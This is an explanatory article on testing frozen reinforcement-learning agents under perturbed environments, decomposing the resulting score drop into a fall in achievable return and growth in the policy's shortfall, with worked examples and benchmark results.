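# Testing frozen agents in perturbed environments: separating test-time effects from training effects

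## The design and the terms it uses

Test-only perturbation measures how well a trained agent performs in conditions that were absent from its training. An experimenter trains the agent in an ordinary environment, stops all learning, deliberately changes the environment, and runs the agent again. Researchers use the method on simulated walking robots, game-playing programs, robot arms that follow written instructions, and language models that operate software. The result is usually a single figure, the drop in the agent's score. This figure is fairly easy to obtain, but interpreting it takes more care and requires a few terms.

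### Agents, policies and returns

In a physics simulation of a two-legged robot, the robot's controller is the agent. The environment is everything the controller acts on: the body, the floor, gravity, and the scoring rule. Many times a second, the agent receives an observation, such as joint angles and speeds, and responds with an action, such as a set of motor torques. The simulator then computes where the body goes next and gives the agent a reward, a number that is high when the robot has moved forward and stayed upright. This repeats until the robot falls or reaches a time limit, and each such run is called an episode.

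The return is the total reward from one episode. A robot that falls early has a low return because it misses the later rewards. The return also varies by chance, through the starting position or random noise, so researchers use the expected return, which they estimate by averaging over many episodes. Many robot and software benchmarks have no running score, so researchers use the success rate instead.

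The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and it is nearly always a neural network. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network's weights by trial and error to increase the expected return. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard formal description, the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state. If the agent has only a partial or noisy view of the state, the description also includes an observation function. This formalism is useful here because a perturbation usually changes one identifiable part of it, such as the transition function when a floor is slippery or the observation function when a sensor is faulty.

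### Three steps and four cells

The design runs as follows.

1. Train clean. The robot learns to walk on a floor with normal grip.
2. Freeze. The experimenter stops all learning, so that the weights stay as they are, along with any statistics the agent gathered in training, such as the running averages that rescale its observations. The policy still reacts to what it observes, and a policy with a memory can still adjust within an episode.
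3. Perturb the test. The experimenter runs the frozen policy on the normal floor and on a slippery one, and compares the returns.

Write J(a,b) for the expected return of an agent trained in condition a and tested in condition b, with c for clean and p for perturbed. The average runs over test episodes and also over training seeds, the random numbers that fix each training run, since two runs of the same procedure produce different policies. The frozen-policy drop is then

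J(c,c) − J(c,p).

Both terms concern the same policies. The agent is the same in both tests, so any difference in results beyond chance must come from the changed environment.

Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran tests of this kind on a simulated walker called Walker2d. They trained it with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, then altered the robot's mass, the friction, the gravity or the wind, or added random noise to its sensors or motors. For several of these perturbations they also trained a second set of agents with the perturbation switched on, which fills all four combinations of training and testing. With sensor noise at a scale of 0.2, averaged over 12 training seeds and 20 test episodes each, the returns were:

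| | Tested clean | Tested perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained clean | J(c,c) = 3723.9 | J(c,p) = 2522.2 |
| Trained perturbed | J(p,c) = 3682.9 | J(p,p) = 3036.1 |

The frozen-policy drop is 1201.7, about a third of the clean return. Test-only perturbation uses the top row alone; the bottom row requires retraining.

In the top row, J(c,c) is the score from a separate clean test after freezing, not the agent's score during training. In the same experiments, the average return was 3128.6 during clean training and 3723.9 in the clean test. Agents try out random variations on their actions while they learn, which probably explains much of the difference. Subtracting the perturbed score from the training score would give a drop of 606.4, about half the correct value.

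### Two meanings of "training effect"

The design is attractive because it separates the effects of a perturbation at test time from "training effects", though only in one of that phrase's two meanings.

In one sense, a training effect is what the perturbation does to learning. If the floor had been slippery from the start of training, the robot might have fallen so early in every attempt that it never found a stride worth repeating, which is a failure of exploration. Its value estimates, the predictions of future return that many algorithms learn alongside the policy, would have been based on different and noisier experience. Credit assignment, which means working out which earlier action gained or lost a later reward, would also have been harder, because a fall might have come from a badly placed foot or just from the floor. Any of these problems could produce a poor walker. Zhao and colleagues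 report that noise during training, especially sensor noise, raised the risk that learning would fail on some tasks. None of these effects can contribute to J(c,c) − J(c,p), because learning ended before the perturbation began.

One set of experiments can easily mix the two kinds of result. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a suite of perturbed reinforcement-learning tasks, includes tests of PPO on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with noise on observations, actions or rewards. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that these tests do not all have the same form. The observation noise and action noise were added at evaluation, after clean training, so those results compare J(c,c) with J(c,p). The reward noise was added during training and the evaluation was noise-free, so that result compares J(c,c) with J(p,c).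 This is a comparison of two differently trained groups of policies in the same test, and it does not measure how a fixed policy degrades. The policies trained with noise could even score higher, since *Robust Gymnasium* suggests that training with disturbances may improve the score in an undisturbed test. A frozen policy that does not take reward as an input cannot react to reward noise.

In its other sense, a training effect is the effect of choices made in clean training on later robustness. The design does not remove this effect, which can be large. In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) trained a simulated arm to throw a ball into a box, and added noise to its observations only at evaluation. They varied the number of random starting set-ups used in training. Returns in this task are negative, and closer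 to zero is better. With one set-up, the return fell from −99.1 in the clean test to −114.8 at a noise variance of 0.2, a drop of 15.7. At the same noise variance, the drop was 54.0 with 5 set-ups and 43.9 with 100. The agent trained on one set-up had the smallest drop, but it also had the lowest return in both tests, so it had less performance to lose.

Zhao and colleagues also found that a smaller network, with 16 units per layer instead of the standard 64, often did better across the perturbed tests. An entropy bonus, a term in the training objective that favours varied actions, usually helped too. On the walker, the training score and the perturbed-test score rose together at first, but with further training the policies began to overfit to the training conditions. Across seven variants of PPO, those with higher training returns tended to score lower under perturbation, with a correlation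 of −0.946 for HalfCheetah under sensor noise. Each correlation rests on only seven points, and a few of the other task-and-perturbation pairs had correlations near zero or positive, so the general direction is more reliable than any one figure.

A frozen-policy drop therefore describes the policies that one training recipe produced. In the table above, PPO policies with two layers of 64 units, trained for 4 million steps, lost a third of their return when their sensors were noisy. The table does not establish that figure for walking robots in general.

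### Why researchers use the design

The plainest reason to test frozen agents is that it takes far less computation than training new ones. Each of those walkers needed 4 million training steps, while twenty test episodes take at most 20,000, given the task's usual limit of 1,000 steps an episode. The saving grows with the number of test conditions, which is how Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, could run frozen policies from 20 algorithms through a grid of 220 perturbation settings.

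The design also works on finished agents, including ones that the experimenter cannot retrain. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) applies it to vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Clean success rates ranged from 79% to 97%, and perturbed success rates from 39.68% to 62.68%. The ranking of the models also changed. AVA-VLA was one point ahead of CogACT in the clean test (95% against 94%) but almost nine points behind under perturbation (49.67% against 58.33%). The one-point difference may not be real, but the larger one is harder to dismiss, and it could not have been predicted from the clean results. *AgentPerturb* (2026) does much the same for language-model agents that carry out multi-step software tasks. It pairs every clean episode with 12 perturbed ones, one for each family of perturbation, and keeps the surrounding software,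 the retry rules and the grader constant. Neither benchmark needs access to the training process, though outsiders can rarely be certain what the training of such models contained.

Testing a frozen agent also resembles deployment. Kirk and colleagues argue that reinforcement-learning algorithms are often too unsafe, and need too much data, to learn from scratch in the real world. Developers train a policy in simulation and then deploy it, so it has to perform reasonably well from the start. Kirk and colleagues also give a reason to keep the policy frozen after deployment. Checking a model for a high-stakes use is expensive, and each update to the weights would probably mean repeating the checks.

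A policy that has only ever seen one version of its world can lose nearly everything. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on agents that learned the video game Breakout with fully predictable controls. In the perturbed test the controls were "sticky": on each step there was a one-in-four chance that the game would repeat the previous action in place of the new one. One agent's score fell from 350.6 to 25.6 and another's from 302.8 to 26.1. That is two training seeds, but the collapse is hard to mistake for noise. ("Frozen" in that paper's title means something else, namely that the image-processing layers kept their random initial weights throughout training.)

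### Related tests in image recognition and reinforcement learning

Work on image classifiers produced a close parallel at about the same time as the experiments on the throwing arm and the walker. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) took the validation photographs (those kept apart from the training set) of ImageNet, a standard image-recognition dataset, and applied 15 kinds of corruption, including blur, fog, snow and sensor noise, each at five levels of severity. They measure a trained classifier's error on clean images, then on each corruption at each severity. In describing the dataset, they tell researchers not to train on the corrupted images. In their protocol, they only discourage the practice, ask anyone who does it to disclose it, and allow training on other distortions. They restrict training this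 way because a network fitted to these particular corruptions would look more robust than it is.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also found that a better score doesn't always mean a smaller drop. They measured networks relative to an older one, AlexNet, whose value on each measure was set at 100. ResNet-50, a newer network, had a corrupted-image error of 76.7, a clear improvement, but its rise in error from clean to corrupted images was 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet's. ResNet-50 made fewer mistakes on corrupted images mainly because it made fewer mistakes in general.

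When the throwing-arm and walker experiments were done, reinforcement learning researchers commonly scored an agent in the same environment it had trained in. Those experiments were early exceptions. Kirk and colleagues later grouped such work under the name zero-shot generalisation, which covers any test in environments different from the training ones, provided the agent gets no training in them or data from them beforehand. A common measure in that literature is the generalisation gap, the expected return in the training environments minus the expected return in the test environments. The frozen-policy drop is the special case in which the training environment is clean and the test environment is perturbed. Many zero-shot tests involve no perturbation. In Procgen, for example, a set of arcade games with computer-generated levels, an agent trains on 200 levels and then plays levels drawn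 from the full range, most of which are new to it.

Kirk and colleagues recommend reporting the gap alongside the test score, never in place of it, because an agent that acts at random will probably have a gap of zero.

Even with both numbers, we can't tell whether a drop in score is the fault of the policy or the shift. With a foggy photograph, a person can make a rough check by seeing whether the object is still recognisable. There is no such easy check for the walker on its slippery floor. Perhaps a shorter stride would have saved most of the lost return, and the policy never learned one. Or perhaps the floor has so little grip that no controller could walk on it at the old speed, in which case the best possible policy would have lost those points too. J(c,c) − J(c,p) can be the same in both cases.

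## What the drop in a frozen agent's score is made of

The frozen-policy drop is the causal effect of the test condition on a fixed set of policies, as long as the starting positions in both tests come from the same distribution. The experimenter can test the same agent in both conditions as often as they like, and the agent carries nothing over from one test to the other, whereas a drug trial has to compare different patients.

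This does not settle whether the policy or the shift caused the drop in score, and the question is badly posed because both did. Similarly, a flight of steps stops a wheelchair but not a pedestrian. The steps caused the wheelchair to stop, because it would have kept rolling on flat ground, but its wheels also caused it to stop, and nobody can say what percentage is due to each.

For robot policies too, the size of the drop depends on the policy as well as the shift. *LocoManiLab* (2026), a testbed for humanoid robots that walk and handle objects, tests twelve policies under low, medium and high levels of change to the scene's appearance, the lighting and the camera, with 20 runs per task at each level. Average success fell with each increase in severity, but some policies lost much less than others. On the tasks classed as "atomic", the policy π0.5 declined less than XR-1 and overtook it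 at the highest level.

### Brittleness or expected loss

Papers still tend to attribute the drop to a single cause. *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control* (2026) trains robot policies on demonstrations under standard conditions, then tests them with dimmed lights or distractor objects. It argues that because training covered only the standard conditions, "any change in success rate reflects the sensitivity of the learned visual representation". Taken literally, this assigns the whole drop to the policy. But dim light may make the camera image noisier, and an extra object may get in the gripper's way, so even a policy with a perfect representation could succeed less often.

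The paper's comparisons support part of the claim. All the policies degraded, but the one built on the paper's image encoder (the part of the network that turns pictures into features) remained the strongest. It degraded far less than a policy built on another encoder, MVP, so the size of the drop does depend on the representation. It also beat a policy built on a third encoder, Qwen3.5 ViT, by roughly 20–30%, but this is weaker evidence. The Qwen policy already had a much lower success rate under standard conditions, and under some perturbations it kept a larger share of that rate than the paper's policy did of its own. The comparison shows that a policy could do better than Qwen's in the perturbed test, but not how much of the gap the perturbation caused.

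Other papers treat the drop as a result of the shift. *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Panaganti and Kalathil, 2022) attributes the poor real-world performance of simulator-trained agents to mismatches in sensor noise, action delay, friction and mass. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism it calls an information deficit. A state that rarely occurs in training supplies little data, and a change in the dynamics can make that state common. A learner with so little experience of the state will probably act badly in it.

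That makes a loss likely but not unavoidable, as Panaganti and Kalathil themselves prove. They construct a case with two possible environments and compare the policy that is optimal in the training environment with a robust policy, which is chosen to maximize its worst-case return across the two. The training-optimal policy's worst-case return is lower than the robust policy's by an amount of the same order as the largest possible gap between any two policies. Both policies face the same pair of environments, so the shift alone cannot account for the difference.

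There is also a little physical evidence that some of the loss is avoidable. *RoboAda* (2026) shows a frozen policy for a robot arm that plans the right route under a 35-newton payload but runs out of time after 280 steps. A version that adapts during the test finishes in 167 steps from the same starting state. With one joint weakened to 80% of its torque, the frozen policy times out after 520 steps, while the adapted version finishes in 217. Two illustrated episodes can't establish success rates, but they show that the loaded or weakened arm could still do the job.

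### The ceiling and the shortfall

A little algebra gives each reading its share of the drop. The ceiling of an environment, written J\*(b) for condition b, is the highest expected return that any policy could reach there with the information available there. The shortfall is the distance between the ceiling and what the tested policy earns:

S(b) = J\*(b) − J(c,b).

Rearranging gives J(c,b) = J\*(b) − S(b). Putting this into the frozen-policy drop for both conditions gives

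J(c,c) − J(c,p) = [J\*(c) − J\*(p)] + [S(p) − S(c)].

The drop equals the fall in the ceiling plus the growth in the shortfall. This is an identity, so it holds for every agent and every perturbation. People who call the drop an expected result of the shift are claiming that most of it is a fall in the ceiling, while those who call it brittleness are claiming that most of it is growth in the shortfall.

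Either change can be negative, although the shortfall can't. A tailwind raises the ceiling for a walking robot. If the frozen policy earns exactly what it earned in still air, the drop is zero, but the shortfall has grown by as much as the ceiling rose. A perturbation can also shrink the shortfall by making the task so hard that good and bad policies score alike.

In many tests both parts are large. One of Panaganti and Kalathil's experiments is a gambling game in which the player bets on heads until she reaches $100, which earns a reward of 1, or has nothing left. Their non-robust policy is fitted to a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Its success rate falls sharply as the coin gets worse, while a robust policy does consistently better. A simple version, in which the player starts with $50, can be worked out by hand. With the 60% coin, staking $1 at a time is optimal and wins almost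 every game. With a 40% coin, the same policy wins fewer than two games in a billion, while the best policy is to stake the whole $50 at once, which wins with probability 0.4. The score therefore drops by almost 1.0. About 0.6 of this is a fall in the ceiling, because even the best policy wins only 40% of games with the worse coin. The other 0.4 is growth in the shortfall, because staking $1 at a time is no longer optimal.

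The words "with the information available there" matter most when the perturbation affects the sensors. The tested policy receives only noisy readings, so the fair ceiling is the best return obtainable from those readings, including past ones if the policy may have a memory. A controller that reads the robot's true position from the simulator will usually score higher than that. Using its score as the ceiling would then overstate the shortfall by including a loss that no policy with the same sensors could have avoided.

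Outside toy problems, nobody knows J\*(p) exactly, so experimenters estimate it, usually by retraining agents under the perturbation. Toy problems are still worth working through because we can calculate the split exactly.

### A cue that is sometimes wrong

An agent sees a cue that reads "left" or "right", each equally often, and chooses a side. The correct choice earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0. In the clean environment the cue is always correct, so the agent learns to follow it and earns 1. At test, the experimenter flips the cue with probability q. The frozen agent still follows it and earns 1 − q on average, a drop of q.

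When q is below one half, the cue is right more often than wrong, so the best policy follows it; when q is above one half, the best policy does the opposite of what the cue indicates. The perturbed ceiling is therefore the larger of q and 1 − q.

| Chance of a flip, q | Frozen agent's return | Perturbed ceiling | Drop | Fall in the ceiling | Growth in the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
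| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

At q = 0.2 the frozen agent does as well as any agent can with that cue. A researcher who compared it with a controller that knew the correct side, and so earned 1, would wrongly report a shortfall of 0.2. At q = 0.9 the drop is much larger, and nearly all of it is avoidable in principle, because a cue that is usually wrong is nearly as informative as one that is usually right. At q = 1 the agent earns nothing, even though the cue has lost no information.

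The shortfall is avoidable in principle in the sense that some policy, possibly one designed with q in mind, could have avoided it in this particular environment. It doesn't mean the agent learned badly, since nothing in training suggested that the cue might reverse, and distrusting the cue would have lowered the agent's training score. The shortfall also depends on how broadly the environment is defined. Suppose each test episode consists of one choice, and q is 0.1 in half of the episodes and 0.9 in the other half, with no sign of which. Across all episodes the cue is right exactly half the time, so the ceiling is 0.5. The cue-following agent reaches that ceiling, so its shortfall is zero. In the q = 0.9 episodes alone, the same agent has a shortfall of 0.8. Anyone who reports a shortfall therefore has to state which environment the ceiling is for.

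### Policies that tie in the clean test

If the agent instead gets three cue readings per choice, each flipped independently with probability 0.2, a policy that uses only the first reading still earns 0.8. A policy that follows the majority is right when all three readings are correct (probability 0.512) or exactly two are (0.384), so it earns 0.896, the ceiling. The one-reading policy's drop of 0.2 therefore consists of a 0.104 fall in the ceiling and a 0.096 shortfall from the new ceiling.

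Both policies earn 1 in the clean test. The three readings always agree there, so the agent sees only two of the eight possible combinations. A policy's actions on the other six don't affect its clean score, which leaves 64 deterministic rules that are perfect in the clean environment. At q = 0.2, their returns range from 0.896 down to 0.608, which is what a rule earns if it goes against the majority whenever the readings disagree. All 64 earn the same return in clean training, so which one an agent learns depends on the learning algorithm, the network and the random seed.

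D'Amour, Heller and colleagues found the same pattern in large networks in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier that Hendrycks and Dietterich also tested on corrupted images, and varied only the random seed. On clean images the copies had a mean accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images the mean was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on clean images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on corrupted ones. The copies differed much less under other corruptions, such as altered brightness, where the standard deviation was 0.3 points.

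A spread between seeds is evidence of avoidable loss. If one seed does much better than another in the perturbed test, and the difference is more than chance, the worse policy has a shortfall of at least that much. But a small spread doesn't show that the shortfall is small. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from what they call structural failure, in which the training data reward the wrong rule and every model learns it. One of their examples is a skin lesion classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged to be cancerous. The cue at q = 0.9 is a structural failure because every seed learns to follow it. Every seed loses 0.9, so the spread is zero while the shortfall is 0.8.

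Even on the pixelated images, the variation between seeds is small compared with the average loss of 56 points. D'Amour and colleagues ran the same test on BiT, a larger classifier pre-trained on a much larger collection of images, and it classified 55.5% of the pixelated images correctly. The images therefore still held enough information for that accuracy, and ResNet-50 fell at least 35.8 points short of what was achievable. It also falls short on clean images, but by at most 24.1 points, since its accuracy there is 75.9%, so at least 11.7 points of the drop must be growth in the shortfall. This is a weak bound, but it requires no retraining.

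All these models are classifiers, which label each image independently. With an agent, the seed also affects which experience the agent collects while learning, and the agent's actions at test time affect what it sees next. Both effects probably widen the differences between seeds.

### How one error leads to more

An agent's wrong action changes the state it must act in next, whereas a classifier's error on one photograph doesn't affect how it classifies the next. If the walker's foot slips, the trunk tilts further than it usually did in training, the network's response to that tilt is unreliable, and the next step may make the problem worse. The perturbation causes the first error, but many of the later ones happen because the policy had little training in the states that follow.

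The classic analysis comes from imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert's actions. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, consider a policy that disagrees with the expert with probability ε in the states the expert visits. An episode has T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. The chance of at least one disagreement along the expert's path is at most Tε, and a disagreement can spoil at most T steps, so the policy's extra cost over the expert is at most

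T²ε.

The bound is tight, because in some problems the extra cost does grow this way. At an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound allows an extra cost of 10 in a 100-step episode and 40 in a 200-step episode. If the effects of errors stayed local, doubling the length would only double the extra cost.

Whether errors compound depends on how easily a mistake can be recovered from. Ross and colleagues prove another bound for a policy with error rate ε in the states it visits. If a single wrong action followed by expert play adds at most u to the cost, the total extra cost is at most uTε. When an expert could get back on course within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows in proportion to the episode's length. But u can be as large as T if one mistake ruins everything that follows, which makes the bound quadratic again. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives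 the same intuition for the squared term, that the learner cannot get back on track after a mistake.

The worst case is unusual. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) argues that popular benchmarks of the time were easy in this respect, and that simply copying the expert solved them well. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) cites more recent theory whose guarantees, in certain settings, do not worsen with episode length. But *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that the error can grow exponentially with episode length when actions are continuous, such as motor torques, even in a system that is stable by itself. This growth comes from feedback between the system and an imperfect policy. Expert data that cover a good range of states avoid it, and preliminary evidence suggests that more complex policies may too.

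Sensitivity to a perturbation at a single step is therefore a poor guide to the drop over a whole episode. *FlowScope* (2026) compares four surgical-robot policies whose average errors per step on recorded demonstrations were nearly identical, at 0.30–0.31 mm. Perturbing the images shifted the positions they predicted by a further 0.19–0.30 mm, and the size of the shift did not track success on the real robot. The policies differed only when they controlled the robot and had to deal with the results of their own actions, such as a missed grasp. A survey, *Physical AI* (2026), also warns that a low imitation error does not guarantee success in operation.

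Agents trained by reinforcement learning are somewhat better protected because they practise in states that their own mistakes produced. But they made those mistakes while training on a clean floor, and a slippery floor will cause different mistakes.

Losses that compound after a first error can count towards either the shortfall or the lower ceiling. If a better policy could have recovered after the walker's first slip, everything lost after that point is part of the shortfall. If no controller could have kept the walker upright, the fall is part of the lower ceiling. An experimenter can't tell these cases apart from the return alone, but can separate first errors from their consequences by, for example, restoring the agent to a familiar state partway through.

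### How large the drop can be

The simulation lemma bounds the drop using only the size of the change in the environment. It applies to a single policy in two environments with the same states and actions but different transitions and rewards. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) states it for rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The largest possible return is then 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ = 0.99.

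Let ε_R be the largest difference in expected reward at any state. Let ε_T be the largest difference between the two distributions over next states, measured by adding up the absolute differences in probability. This sum counts every shift of probability twice, once where it leaves and once where it arrives, so the share of probability that moves is ε_T/2. From any starting state, the policy's expected returns in the two environments differ by at most

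ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²).

The squared term makes the lemma's bound grow rapidly with task length. With γ = 0.99 and unchanged rewards, a perturbation that redirects 1% of the probability at each step (ε_T = 0.02) gives a bound of 99, when the largest possible difference is 100. At ε_T = 0.1 the bound is 495, which exceeds that maximum and is therefore uninformative.

The usual proof is loose because it counts the same probability more than once. At every step it charges for another ε_T/2 of probability going astray, as if all of it had still been on course. After enough steps the proof has charged for more than the entire probability, even though an episode that has already gone astray can't do so a second time. Lobel and Parr instead follow the overlap between the two distributions over states. At each step at least a fraction 1 − ε_T/2 of the remaining overlap survives, so the overlap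 shrinks towards zero and never passes it. Their bound is

1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)).

The bound is about 50 and 83 in the two cases above. No smaller bound is possible from these quantities alone, because Lobel and Parr construct a pair of environments that reaches it. In the version with unchanged rewards, the agent in one environment stays in a good state forever and earns 1 at each step. In the other, it has probability ε_T/2 at each step of slipping into a state that it never leaves and where it earns nothing, much like a robot that cannot stand up again after a fall.

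Real drops are often far smaller than the bound, which assumes that the perturbation is at its worst in every state and that any diversion leads to a worthless state. A slippery patch, for example, matters only if the robot walks on it, and even then it may only make the robot wobble.

The lemma also doesn't determine how much of the drop is a fall in the ceiling and how much is shortfall. If the agent in the slipping environment has no other action available, the whole loss is a fall in the ceiling. If it also has an action that never slips and is equally good in the clean environment, the whole loss is shortfall, since clean training gave it no reason to favour the safe action. Lobel and Parr do bound the shortfall alone, showing that a policy that is optimal in one environment falls short of the best policy in the other by at most twice the simulation bound. The best perturbed policy loses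 at most the simulation bound when moved to the clean environment. The clean-optimal policy does at least as well there, and it loses at most the same amount when moved to the perturbed environment.

### When the observations mislead

Perturbing observations leaves the transitions and rewards unchanged, but it changes what an optimal policy can be. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) model the worst case as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. An adversary shows the agent a false state from an allowed set, such as all positions within the error range of a GPS receiver. The agent acts on the false state, but the environment moves on from the true one. The model scores each policy against the adversary that is worst for that policy.

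Their example has three states and two actions. In each state, one action earns 1 and the other earns nothing, and the discount factor is 0.99. Without an adversary, the optimal policy earns 100 from any starting state. If an adversary can replace the observed state with any other, that policy earns 0, because the adversary can always make it choose the wrong action. A policy that picks actions at random earns 50 with or without the adversary, because its actions don't depend on the observed state.

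An ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy, which never chooses at random and is the best policy from every starting state. Zhang and colleagues prove that both properties can fail under an adversary. In the example, one of the two actions is right in two of the three states. A policy that always takes it earns 100 when it starts in either of those states and 0 when it starts in the third, where random choice earns 50. No policy that relies on the current observation alone is best from all three, so the perturbed ceiling depends on how often episodes start in each state, which the experimenter has to specify. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) later proposed training the agent and the adversary in alternation to look for a good policy.

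The frozen policy loses 100 points whether or not the adversary responds to the policy, but what the drop is made of also depends on this. Suppose the experimenter finds the substitution that reduces the clean-optimal policy's score to 0 and then keeps it fixed. In this example, the substitution always shows the second state in place of the first, and the first in place of the second and third. A policy fitted to it can still earn the full 100, so the ceiling hasn't moved and the entire drop is shortfall, as with the cue that is always flipped. If the adversary can choose a new substitution for every policy, fitting a policy to one substitution no longer works, and the ceiling falls.

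Zhang and colleagues also show that the loss to the worst adversary is at most a constant times the largest change that an allowed substitution can make to the policy's action probabilities. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, the constant is about 19,800, so the bound is useful only when those probabilities shift by less than about half a percentage point. It still gives a reason to train policies that respond similarly to similar observations. But a policy that ignores its observations does this perfectly, and the random policy, which is one example, earns only half of what was available in the clean environment.

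## Choosing the perturbation

The ceiling is rarely known exactly, but for some perturbations the experimenter can show with a short argument whether it falls, rises or stays the same. Choosing one of these perturbations makes a measured drop much easier to interpret.

### Specifying a perturbation

A label such as "sensor noise" or "stronger gravity" is too vague for another laboratory to repeat the test. In RobustRLlib, their benchmark of frozen policies, Chen and colleagues describe every perturbation with seven fields. The source is where the change enters, such as the physics or the observations, and the factor is the exact quantity changed, such as gravity. The mode is how the code produces the change: with a fixed value, a random draw, an adversary's choice, variation over time, or a combination of several changes. The magnitude is the distance from normal. The resampling rule sets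 whether the code draws a new value at every step, once per episode or never. The last two fields are an optional schedule, for changes that vary within an episode, and the random seed.

How often the error is redrawn can matter as much as its magnitude. Suppose a joint sensor has an error with a standard deviation of 0.1. A policy with a memory can average several readings to recover some of the lost accuracy if the code redraws the error at every step, but not if the code draws it once and holds it for the whole episode. The units matter too. Chen and colleagues use both a noise of 0.10 on every sensor and a noise of 0.10 times each sensor's usual spread, which can be very different when one sensor measures angles and another speeds.

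The whole benchmark has 273 settings. The main grid contains 220 of them, each of which changes one factor. Another 44 compare different modes on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and the remaining nine include combinations of several changes. Chen and colleagues sort the main grid into four severity levels, from Q1 (closest to normal) to Q4, separately for each task and factor. These are four of its rows, where × means "times the normal value":

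| Task and factor | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, gravity | 10% weaker or stronger | 20% either way | 30% either way | 40% either way |
| CarRacing (driving), actuator strength | ×0.8, ×1.2 | ×0.6 | ×1.4 | ×0.4, ×1.6 |
| FetchReach (robot arm), actuator strength | ×0.4 | ×0.2 | ×0.1 | ×2 |
| PointMaze (steering through a maze), altered actions | weaken the command by 0.6 | weaken its goal-directed part, strength 0.6 | the same, strength 0.8 | rotate the command by 70° |

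### Where the perturbation enters

Chen and colleagues distinguish six sources of perturbation: observations, actions, dynamics, latency, task content and rewards. The list should also include changes to the starting state, and rewards need separate treatment.

Perturbing the observations can lower the best achievable return but never raise it. An agent with clean readings could add the same noise itself and then follow the best policy for noisy readings, so its best achievable return is at least as high. This holds for blur, missing sensors and false readings, as long as the perturbation adds no information that the clean readings lacked.

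A similar argument applies to actions that the code alters after the policy has chosen them, provided the agent could have chosen the altered action itself. Some of these alterations barely reduce the performance of an agent that knows about them. One RobustRLlib setting adds 0.05 to every motor command, and an agent that knew this could subtract 0.05 first. In the PointMaze row, if the rotation at Q4 always goes the same way, an agent could aim 70° the other way and lose little. The Q1 setting in that row reduces the available force, which no policy can restore. Q1, the mildest level, therefore probably lowers the best achievable performance more than Q4, the most severe.

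Changes to the dynamics can raise or lower the ceiling. For the walking robots, the grid includes motors at 1.4 times their normal strength. An agent could divide its commands by 1.4 and move exactly as before, with a slightly smaller penalty for large commands. The ceiling is therefore at least as high as in the clean environment, and the shortfall must grow by at least the whole drop. With motors at 0.6 times normal strength, an agent can compensate with larger commands only until they reach their limit, so the ceiling may fall. Chen and colleagues place both settings in Q4, so an average over that level mixes the two cases. When gravity changes, an agent cannot cancel the change in its weight by rescaling its commands.

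Changing the initial state keeps the rules the same but alters how much work remains. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, study this in Overcooked, a game in which two characters make onion soup and serve it. They put an onion or a dish on an empty counter, or onions in an empty pot, and allow only starting states that could have arisen in play from the standard one. This keeps the starts realistic, but the fall in the ceiling is limited by how quickly an agent can restore the standard start. If that takes k steps, the agent loses at most about what it could have earned in those steps. An onion on a counter is easy to pick up, and one already in the pot may save work. Some realistic starts can't be undone, though, since a walking robot can end up on its back during an ordinary run and may be unable to get up.

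The effect of latency on the ceiling depends on how predictable the world is. Suppose a light is on at the left or the right, and an agent earns a reward of 1 at each step for pressing the button on the lit side. In training it sees the light without delay, so it learns to copy what it sees. At test, the experimenter delays the observation by one step. If the light changes sides with probability 0.1 at each step, the delayed observation is right 90% of the time and copying it is still the best policy, so the whole drop of 0.1 in average reward is a fall in the ceiling. With a delay of two steps, the ceiling falls to 0.82. But if the light changes sides at every step, a one-step delay makes the copying agent always wrong, while an agent that presses the opposite button is right every time after the first step, so nearly all of the drop is growth in the shortfall.

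Robots lie between these cases. In a simulator without randomness, a policy that remembers its recent commands can in principle work out where the body is now from where it was a few steps ago. A memoryless policy can't do this, so the best performance it can reach under delay is lower. RobustRLlib includes late observations, late actions and irregular control periods, in which the robot holds each command for a varying time.

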